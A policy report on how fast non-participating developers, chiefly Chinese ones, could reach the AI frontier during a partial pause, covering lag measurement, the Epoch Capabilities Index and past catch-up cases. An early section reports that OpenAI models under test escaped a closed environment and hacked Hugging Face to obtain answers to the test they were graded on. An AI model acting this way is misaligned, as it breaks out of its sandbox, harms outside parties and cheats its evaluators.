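# How Quickly Outsiders Would Catch Up During a Partial AI Pause

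## What a partial pause is and what has to be estimated

A partial pause is a halt or slowdown in building stronger AI models that applies to only some developers. The developers or countries that take part form a coalition, and any that stay out are outsiders. A pause would be partial if every US company stopped while Chinese companies carried on, or if two US companies stopped and a third did not. Outsiders keep working during the pause, and once one of them reaches the frontier, meaning the highest capability any developer has reached so far, the coalition no longer holds back the most capable AI in the world. The number of months this takes limits what the pause can achieve.

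### Who builds frontier models, and from what

A developer needs compute (chips and computing time), methods, data and staff. Training a model means feeding it text and other data and adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until its output improves. Both training and the many experiments before it use compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of AI pauses, splits a company's compute among three uses that compete for the same machines: serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. A company that gives up capability research can therefore keep using its chips and earning revenue from customers.

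Methods are the model designs and training recipes. Data was once mostly human writing, but now includes much output from other models. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient and says democracies hold a substantial lead in it. Methods, data and people cross borders more easily than data centers do, and much of the rest of this report depends on that difference.

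As of December 2026, the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest generally available models. Their nearest followers are Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Moonshot's Kimi-K3, announced in July 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It matched or beat the best US models then available on some benchmarks, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found it months behind on a broader measure. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also estimates that Chinese models are several months or more behind, and says Chinese developers are short of compute because of US export controls and limited capital. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai acknowledges that Chinese models still trail the most advanced US ones.

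### Why the question became practical in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted a mathematician who doubted that the company wanted to slow down at all. According to a summary by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Anthropic's condition was that the leading laboratories of several countries stop together and prove that they had stopped, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors and make nobody much safer.

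OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test on which OpenAI was grading them (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The evaluation group METR later counted roughly 700 AI agents in the attack, which lasted six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*), which amounted to a partial pause by a single company.

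A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter urging Washington to back joint work with other countries on tools for deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances. More than 1,100 people signed within days, and IFP, another Washington think tank, later put the number above 1,300. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They said the obstacle was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for holding frontier development below its maximum speed without necessarily halting it.

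On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general direction within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By November Amodei was proposing legislation with speed limits, but he still rejected a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

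Coordination among democracies alone would be a partial pause in the sense used here, with China as the main outsider. Nothing suggests that China would join soon. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain their country. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. The dispute about safety therefore comes to depend on how many months long the US lead is, and the method of counting those months matters a great deal.

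### Halting, slowing and holding back

People use the word "pause" for arrangements that leave outsiders in quite different positions.

The simplest partial pause is a halt on training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, describes one way to enforce it, in which the government requires companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for building stronger models, including models for internal use. The frontier then stops advancing while outsiders try to reach it. They can keep learning from the coalition's existing models, which remain on sale, but no better ones are released. A halt would not stop all progress. The group concedes that companies might stockpile training data for when the halt ends, and that their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run the models they have.

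In a slowdown, the frontier keeps advancing, but slowly. One of the same group's proposals would reserve 70 percent of a company's compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would bar companies from using any model less than about nine months old in AI research. Whether outsiders ever reach the frontier depends on how fast they can progress on their own. They also keep receiving help, since they can learn from each new model from the coalition.

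During a hold on release, a company keeps building but keeps the result to itself, so this is not a pause by the definition above, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. Anthropic's staff had a version of the Mythos Preview model from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Later that year, Anthropic suspended two other models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described August 2026 as a lull at the frontier without any formal agreement, and pointed to a White House plan to vet models before wide release.

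During a hold on release, outsiders lose access to the newest outputs, and the frontier may be moving further ahead of them out of public view. Yet the public rankings show outsiders drawing closer, because those rankings mostly cover released models. When Kimi-K3 appeared to have caught up, for example, scaling01 thought the strongest US models were probably finished but still in-house.

### Lag is not catch-up time

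The usual measure of a lead is the lag, the number of months since the leader first had the follower's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on a single date, in points on some scale. Catch-up time is the number of months an outsider would need to reach the frontier if the leaders stopped today. Lag describes past progress, so anyone with good test results can measure it, but catch-up time has to be forecast because the leaders have not stopped.

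The two differ because the follower's progress comes partly from diffusion and partly from its own research. Diffusion is everything the follower gains from the leaders' models, methods, staff or secrets. Progress from its own research would continue even if nothing more came from the leaders.

Suppose two people are running along a straight road at 200 meters a minute, with one six minutes, or 1,200 meters, behind the other. An elastic cord between them pulls the follower forward in proportion to how far it is stretched, without slowing the leader. At 1,200 meters, the cord supplies 160 of the follower's 200 meters a minute, and the follower's own legs supply the other 40. The leader then stops, while the follower keeps running.

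| Minutes since the leader stopped | Distance left (meters) | Follower's speed (meters a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 3 | 705 | 134 |
| 6 | 374 | 90 |
| 9 | 152 | 60 |
| 12 | 3 | 40 |

In this example, a follower that is six months behind when the leader pauses takes twelve months to catch up. Diffusion from the leader weakens as the capability gap narrows, so toward the end the follower has only its own slow research to rely on. The six-month lag is accurate, but it describes a follower behind a leader that is still advancing and, through diffusion, helping the follower advance too.

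The same lag can lead to very different catch-up times. A follower who ran all 200 meters a minute unaided would arrive in six minutes, and this is the only case in which the catch-up time equals the lag. If legs and cord each supplied half the speed, the chase would take a little over eight minutes. So even a careful measurement of the lag can't settle how long a pause would last unless we also know how much of the follower's speed comes from legs and how much from the cord.

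The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up after a US halt because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan inferred from those figures that a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up are consistent only if diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, the same share used for the runners above. That 80 percent is derived from the forecasters' judgment, and nobody has measured it directly. If Chinese developers depend less on American ones, China would catch up sooner.

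Analysts' published forecasts are a different kind of estimate. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview roughly nine to eleven months after its April announcement, compared with a lag of about five months at the time of writing. But these forecasts extend trends from years in which the leaders kept advancing and their progress helped followers advance too.

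The same example can show the effect of a slowdown. If the leader slows to 50 meters a minute, slightly faster than the follower can move unaided, the follower never overtakes. But the gap shrinks toward 75 meters, and if the leader stopped at that point, the follower would catch up in less than two minutes, compared with twelve before the slowdown. If the leader slows to 30 meters a minute, it loses the lead after about 21 minutes. Gan derives the general rule that a leader stays ahead if it progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research, but that any pace slow enough to shrink the gap also shortens the time the leader could later halt before being caught.

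The cord example is a simplification, and it may understate how quickly outsiders would catch up. The follower's legs stay the same speed in the example, whereas an outsider's research speeds up as it installs more chips and its own models begin to help. The cord also pulls gradually, but an outsider that stole a frontier model's parameters would close most of the gap at once, and the AI Futures Project considers US companies far from secure against a determined state. Finally, the example assumes that the pull weakens as the gap narrows. This seems reasonable because there is less to learn from a leader who is barely ahead, but a training method picked up from a rival may be worth just as much to a close follower as to a distant one.

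An estimate for real developers has to fill in each part of the example:

1. Measure the present lag and capability gap, allowing for models that the leaders have not released.
2. Check how long followers took to catch up on earlier occasions.
3. Estimate diffusion channel by channel: distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one; open-weight releases and published research; and staff moves, leaks and theft.
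4. Estimate how fast outsiders could go with only their own researchers and chips.
5. Combine these into a catch-up time, with a range that reflects how uncertain the division between diffusion and own research is.
6. Repeat the calculation for different coalitions, since a developer that joins is no longer racing and no longer supplies the remaining outsiders with new models to learn from.

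## Measuring how far behind the outsiders are

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese developers six weeks to ten months behind American ones. Part of that range is real, since a follower can be nearly level at coding and far behind in mathematics, but much of it comes from how people measure the lag. The current lag doesn't by itself determine how long a pause could last, as tilmanr and Schaeffer also argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), but any estimate of a pause's possible length has to start from it.

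### From a test score to a number of months

To measure a lag, an analyst tests the follower's best model, finds when a leading model first reached the same score on that test, and counts the months since then.

One test is rarely enough, because models outgrow tests quickly and are uneven across subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The expected score on a test is

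score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get 50 percent, and a steep slope means that scores rise sharply around that point. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the observed ones. Two models can then share a scale even if they took different tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch pins the scale at two models, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

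Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. This is between the scores of two American models, GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so the lag depends on how the analyst treats the gap between those two scores.

| Where the count starts | Date | Lag on April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the slightly weaker leader, GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 8.4 months |
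| Point where a straight line between the two leaders crosses 151.6 | about September 24, 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Release of the slightly stronger leader, Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 5.0 months |

The bottom row follows the definition of lag most literally, but it understates how far behind the follower is, because Google had probably passed 151.6 some time before it had a model at 153.5. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line through each country's releases and measure the distance between the lines. This makes the result less sensitive to any one release date, but it hides sudden changes of pace.

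The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. Until the follower releases something better, its lag grows by one month every month, because the date it is matched to doesn't change. Kimi K2.6's lag, for example, had grown from 5.0 months to 6.3 by May 28. A Chinese model's lag is therefore smallest on the day it comes out, which is when most people compute it. Epoch calculates the lag for every day in a period and averages the results.

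### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models (those that customers can use but not download). The average gap was 8 points on the ECI, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch also found that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months, nearly three months longer than the lag Epoch reports.

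Most of the difference comes from an allowance for statistical uncertainty in ECI scores. Epoch refits the index many times on resampled test results and counts a follower as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the refits. This rule is lenient, since a model that scores lower in 94 percent of the refits still counts as having caught up. If the follower's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher, Epoch's estimate of the lag rises from four months to six.

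That leaves about a month, probably because the frontier advances in steps as models are released. Epoch counts from the last day before a clearly stronger leader became available, as in the bottom row of the table above. Dividing by a trend instead assumes that the frontier rose smoothly and passed the follower's level somewhat earlier.

Dividing the gap by a trend also has a weakness, because the leaders may not have covered those particular points at the average speed. Epoch likens the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. More recently the frontier has moved much faster, rising from 159.4 in late April to 174 on November 9. If the scale did not change over that period, the rate was about 27 points a year, at which 8 points take less than four months. Counting back to a date avoids this problem because it uses the time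 the leaders actually took.

Epoch AI refits the whole ECI as new test results arrive, so every score except the two fixed ones can change. OpenAI's o3 stood at 144.2 when Epoch published its first ECI comparison in October 2025, and at 147.3 by May 2026. Moonshot's original Kimi K2 rose from 134.8 to 140.6, although the model itself had not changed. In October, Epoch described the gap between open and closed models as 7 points, similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. By May, o3 and GPT-5 were only 2.7 points apart.

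These revisions can't explain why 8-point gaps corresponded to lags of both four and seven months, because Epoch took the lag and the gap from the same version of the index. But they do make the change from 7 points in October to 8 in May poor evidence that the gap widened. Revisions affect lags in months less, because refitting tends to move leaders and followers of similar strength together.

### What the measurements found

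In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the lag had averaged three months over almost three years, starting in January 2023. In May 2026 it found a lag of four months, but that figure covers only the first five months of 2026. The two figures are consistent with a slowly growing lag but don't establish one.

Epoch has found longer lags on narrower subjects. Its dated list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a cybersecurity version of the index. On that version, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. The lag in September was about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, puts the cyber lag at four to seven months. Axios,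 in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), reported that in May Amodei placed China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. That figure is his own judgment, and his company has a stake in the answer, but he also had access to models that outsiders could not test. Although there are few cyber figures, they deserve extra weight because the fear behind the 2026 proposals is largely of AI agents that hack.

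The longest measured lags come from private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Across 17 tests, 8 private and 9 public, with results running into spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six months behind on the public ones. The method measures lags on each test separately, without a combined index. It sets thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on January 20, 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months for each. The estimates use about 110 such crossings. Counting only Chinese models as followers changed almost nothing from mid-2024 onward.

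Followers look closer on agentic tests, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four recent tests of software engineering, web research and customer-service work, and ran most of the models themselves. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. The newer Kimi-K3 scored above Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest American models on sale. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because they don't think the tests measure real work well.

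The choice of index can affect the measured lag more than the choice of model. When Moonshot released Kimi-K3 in July 2026, scaling01 measured its lag in the same way on two indexes. Kimi-K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models for buyers. On a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or six months by trend lines. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, which Kimi-K3 handles well. The ECI also draws on hard mathematics, where Kimi-K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A government worried about automated AI research might reasonably care more about coding and therefore prefer the shorter estimate.

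The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released on April 24, 2026. The Decoder reported the results under a headline about China falling behind. CAISI scored DeepSeek's model at 46 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, compared with 63 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 percent for GPT-5.5. Google had a model at about DeepSeek's level in November 2025, so the lag on this test was roughly five months. However, CAISI's scores for the two American models were about six points lower than those from the test's makers, so comparing CAISI's score for DeepSeek with the makers' scores for the American models would overstate the lag.

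A larger number, "up to nine months," circulated in late November. It comes from the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) and is a projection of how far Chinese models may slip under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Events were moving in that direction. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. A US rule that took effect on November 19, restricting Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing.

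Delays of that size would be enough to produce a nine-month lag. A lag of six months in November becomes nine by the end of February if no better Chinese model appears in the meantime. But Chinese developers can partly make up for such delays by improving models they already have. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 the same week, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says it performs like models three or four times its size. Nine months is at the high end of the evidence for late 2026, but it is quite plausible as a forecast for spring 2027.

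### Lags among American developers

Among the leading US companies, the lag is so short that these methods can barely detect it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and two days later Epoch's newsletter gave it a record ECI of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By November 17, Epoch had found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2, as it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but about level with Fable 5.2 as a coding agent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on the same Artificial Analysis index on October 28, when only selected users had access to it.

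Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025. Because releases are so frequent, the leader often changes, and a company that stopped alone would probably lose its lead within two months. Rankings within the United States also change too fast for a single measurement to mean much. In July, scaling01 found Google behind the best Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index, but Google led the index three months later.

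Other American companies are further back, though closer than the Chinese ones. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, just below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before. The last leading model that Muse Spark clearly beat was GPT-5.2 Pro, released four months before Muse Spark. These comparisons put Muse Spark two to four months behind, while the same comparisons put Kimi K2.6 five to eight months behind that month.

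### Which way the figures err

Developers of open-weight models appear to tune them to public tests more heavily than the leading closed developers do. Epoch gives this as a probable reason why open-weight models do relatively worse on private tests. Such tuning makes any lag measured on public tests too short. In the 17-test comparison, the public and private results differ by about four months, which is a rough estimate of the error.

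Flaws in the private tests may account for some of those four months, though. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. Both errors make the lag look too long. However, people may use models for work unlike any test, and companies with many business customers have more data on such work. The lag on ordinary work could therefore be longer than even the private tests suggest, but nobody has measured it.

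Unreleased models also make the lag look too short, provided that the leaders hold theirs back for longer than the followers do. Suppose a leader waits several months between finishing a model and releasing it, and a follower waits a shorter time. The lag between finished models is then

lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended. They estimate 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, a closely related model, if Mythos was finished in mid-February. Chinese delays are less well known, but scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the United States could alone account for about a month of the difference. If American companies wait two to four months and Chinese companies wait about one, the correction is one to three months.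 Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new. That is a fair reason not to adjust the trend, but today's figure is still off by the size of the correction.

The correction depends on how long a leader held back the older model that the follower has now equaled. Holding back the newest model widens the capability gap but leaves the lag unchanged. In mid-April 2026, Anthropic's best generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored slightly below a Google model from February, so by public scores Anthropic looked two months behind. But its staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since February, and scaling01 estimates that model's score at 161, higher than anything in Epoch's table at the end of May. Adding it would have increased Kimi K2.6's gap from 7.8 points to 9.4 without changing the date on which leaders first passed Kimi's score of 151.6. In a pause, outsiders would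 have to close that larger gap, since the frontier includes models that nobody outside the company can use. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, as saying that the gap may be widening because US companies have many models they haven't released.

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller than any measurement in months does. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026. The points come from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent means very little, because the scale's zero point is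 arbitrary. Adding a thousand points to every model's rating would cut the percentage by about two-fifths without changing any votes.

Other percentage gaps are also misleading when readers treat them as time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and a record-low 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. On the ECI, a small percentage gap can represent a long time. At the end of May, Kimi K2.6 was 5 percent below the best American score, or about half a year behind. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, was only 21 percent below that score, despite three years of the fastest progress the field had seen.

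Most of the measurements above compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the relevant comparison for a partial pause is between participants and outsiders. This difference has mattered little for China so far, because its best models have mostly been open. In Epoch's May table, the strongest closed Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, scored 150.2, below the open Kimi K2.6. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed, figures for open-weight models would make China look further behind than it was. Those figures would already be badly wrong for an American outsider such as Meta.

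### A range for late 2026

A defensible estimate is that the best released Chinese models are five to eight months behind the best released American ones. The low end fits the agentic results and Kimi-K3's ECI score at launch. The high end allows for private tests, discounted somewhat for their errors, and for the late Chinese releases of the autumn. Epoch's headline figure of four months is below this range because it depends on the lenient 5 percent rule, though Epoch's strict count of six months is within it. The best recent measurement on cyber tasks alone is six to seven months. Axios reported a similar judgment in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) from David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead official on AI, who in June put the US lead at six to nine months.

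Counting unreleased models raises the estimated gap to roughly six to ten months, with a central estimate of seven or eight. The added months are less certain than the rest because they depend on release delays that companies seldom disclose. The corresponding gap among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is zero to two months, which is within the margin of error of any of these methods.

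## How fast followers have caught up before

Developers have taken between less than a month and two years to match a rival's new AI system. The table lists the best-known cases. Each interval starts when the first system became public and ends when a follower had something comparable. Like catch-up time, it measures how long a follower needed to reach a fixed level.

| First system | Follower | Months | Follower's compute | What was public |
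|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Gopher (DeepMind, December 2020) | 7 | About twice GPT-3's | A detailed paper, but no parameters |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022), the first successful replication | 23 | A training run about seven times cheaper | The paper, and two years of later research and free software |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, November 2020) | RoseTTAFold (University of Washington, June 2021), somewhat less accurate | 7 | A university group's; no comparable figure | Contest results and an outline of the method |
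| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (Google, December 2023) | 9 | Undisclosed, probably more than GPT-4's | Test scores and a product on sale, but almost nothing about the method |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024), open-weight | 16 | About 120 times GPT-3's | The same, and over a year of other companies' research |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 4 | Perhaps a tenth of o1's | Test scores and a product on sale |
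| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Kimi-K3 (Moonshot, July 2026), the first from China | 5 | Undisclosed; the model has 2.8 trillion parameters | A product on sale |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability (Anthropic, April 2026) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | Under 1 | Undisclosed | Test results, with access for selected organizations |

The systems in the first six rows are all obsolete, but they are still useful because enough information has come out since to explain why each follower took as long as it did.

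### Seven months or two years after GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper on how it built GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but kept the parameters private and sold access to the model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, later traced how similar models spread, using case studies of GPT-3 and eight other models.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out. Google's AI researchers, who then worked separately from DeepMind under the same parent company, took about 18 months to pass GPT-3 with a model called PaLM. Both groups had the chips, data and engineers they needed from the start. Cottier concluded that they were held back because they hadn't realized how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. DeepMind's researchers were close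 to seeing this when GPT-3 came out, and Google's were further from it.

Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3, but Cottier estimates that the project itself lasted only 78 days. By then the work had become much easier. He puts the cost of Meta's final training run at $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, largely because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Including experiments and failed runs, the totals were about $6 million and $49 million. Free software for training large models had also improved, and Meta's core team had 11 people while OpenAI's had 25. The 23 months therefore mostly reflect the time before Meta started, and an outsider during a pause would have strong reason to start immediately.

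Lack of money kept most other would-be followers out. Cottier was 85 percent confident that nobody had publicly built a GPT-3-like model in those two years without the involvement of a specialized machine learning company with more than $10 million. Compute was the main obstacle, followed by experienced staff. Data was a minor expense. He estimated that a typical project spent about 30 times as much on compute as it would have cost to collect GPT-3's training text.

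Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scaling behind it, another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgment, but it suggests that publication saved the nearest rivals months rather than years.

DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, a year after producing it. Anyone relying on announcements would have thought DeepMind took 19 months to pass GPT-3. An outsider could also delay announcing its models during a pause and reach the frontier long before the coalition found out.

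### New methods spread faster than larger training runs

GPT-4 owed much of its strength to scale, and OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. Google announced Gemini Ultra almost nine months after GPT-4's release and about 16 months after GPT-4 finished training. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus nearly twelve months after GPT-4's release. Meta took 16 months from that release to produce an open-weight model of similar strength, Llama 3.1 405B, and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. Followers had to assemble far more compute than they had used for earlier models and work out methods that OpenAI kept secret, and nobody has established how much of the delay came from each.

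AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, depended more on a new design than on scale. DeepMind presented its results and outlined the method at a contest in November 2020, but held back the full paper and code until the following July. By then, about seven months after the contest, a small academic team had nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The team's system, RoseTTAFold, was still less accurate. About a year later, in 2022, another group matched AlphaFold 2 with OpenFold, with DeepMind's published code to work from.

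The quickest of the older cases began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, and hid most of that working from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that OpenAI gave away the most important fact by releasing the model. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model think longer would make it more capable, but they didn't know whether this would work at scale. Once OpenAI had proved that it did, competitors could move staff and chips to an approach they knew would work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once someone had shown it was possible.

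R1 also took relatively little compute to train. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on an earlier model, GPT-4o, and used relatively little compute for the additional training. The four-month lag is also approximate. DeepSeek had released a preview version by November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, and R1's scores were close to those of the full o1, which OpenAI had released six weeks before R1.

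A follower can often apply a new method to a model it already has, as DeepSeek did with R1, but to match a larger training run it has to get more chips or wait for better ones. This probably explains why R1 arrived sooner than any of the rivals to GPT-3 or GPT-4. The pattern is not consistent, though, since DeepMind took no longer to pass GPT-3 than the academics took to approach AlphaFold 2. Outside AI, Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips as technologies in which leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Both depend on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. A coalition that led mainly in chips would therefore keep its lead longer than one that led mainly in ideas.

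Copying a method still takes time. Epoch notes that even a company that understood a rival's innovation on the day of release would need a new training run, which might last three months. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they are evidently doing more than copying other companies' methods. Epoch treats the three months as a disadvantage for the follower because the leaders keep improving in the meantime. If a halt stopped the leaders from improving, the follower would lose no ground while its run finished.

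### Two matches in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Yet about three weeks after the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5, already on general sale, was nearly as good. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed it.

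Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. With 95 percent intervals, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be from 3 to 56 percent and Mythos's from 7 to 65 percent. The test was also easier than a real attack, because the simulated network had no active defenses. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model found vulnerabilities equally well when its users gave it more help.

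OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.5 in three weeks, so it must have been building the model before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Two companies whose models are improving at a similar pace would then reach the same hacking ability at about the same time, even if neither learned anything from the other. If a pause had begun on the day Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI had stayed out, OpenAI would have matched Mythos's hacking ability in less than a month, with the timing depending on what it already had in training.

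China is taking longer. In May, Amodei estimated that China would reach Mythos's level in six to twelve months, which means between November 2026 and May 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong. In October, the cyber lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was almost as long as the time since Mythos's announcement in April, so it's hard to tell whether GLM-5.3 had quite caught up. On general capability, scaling01's trend line for China as a whole reaches Mythos's level between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027, with 90 percent confidence.

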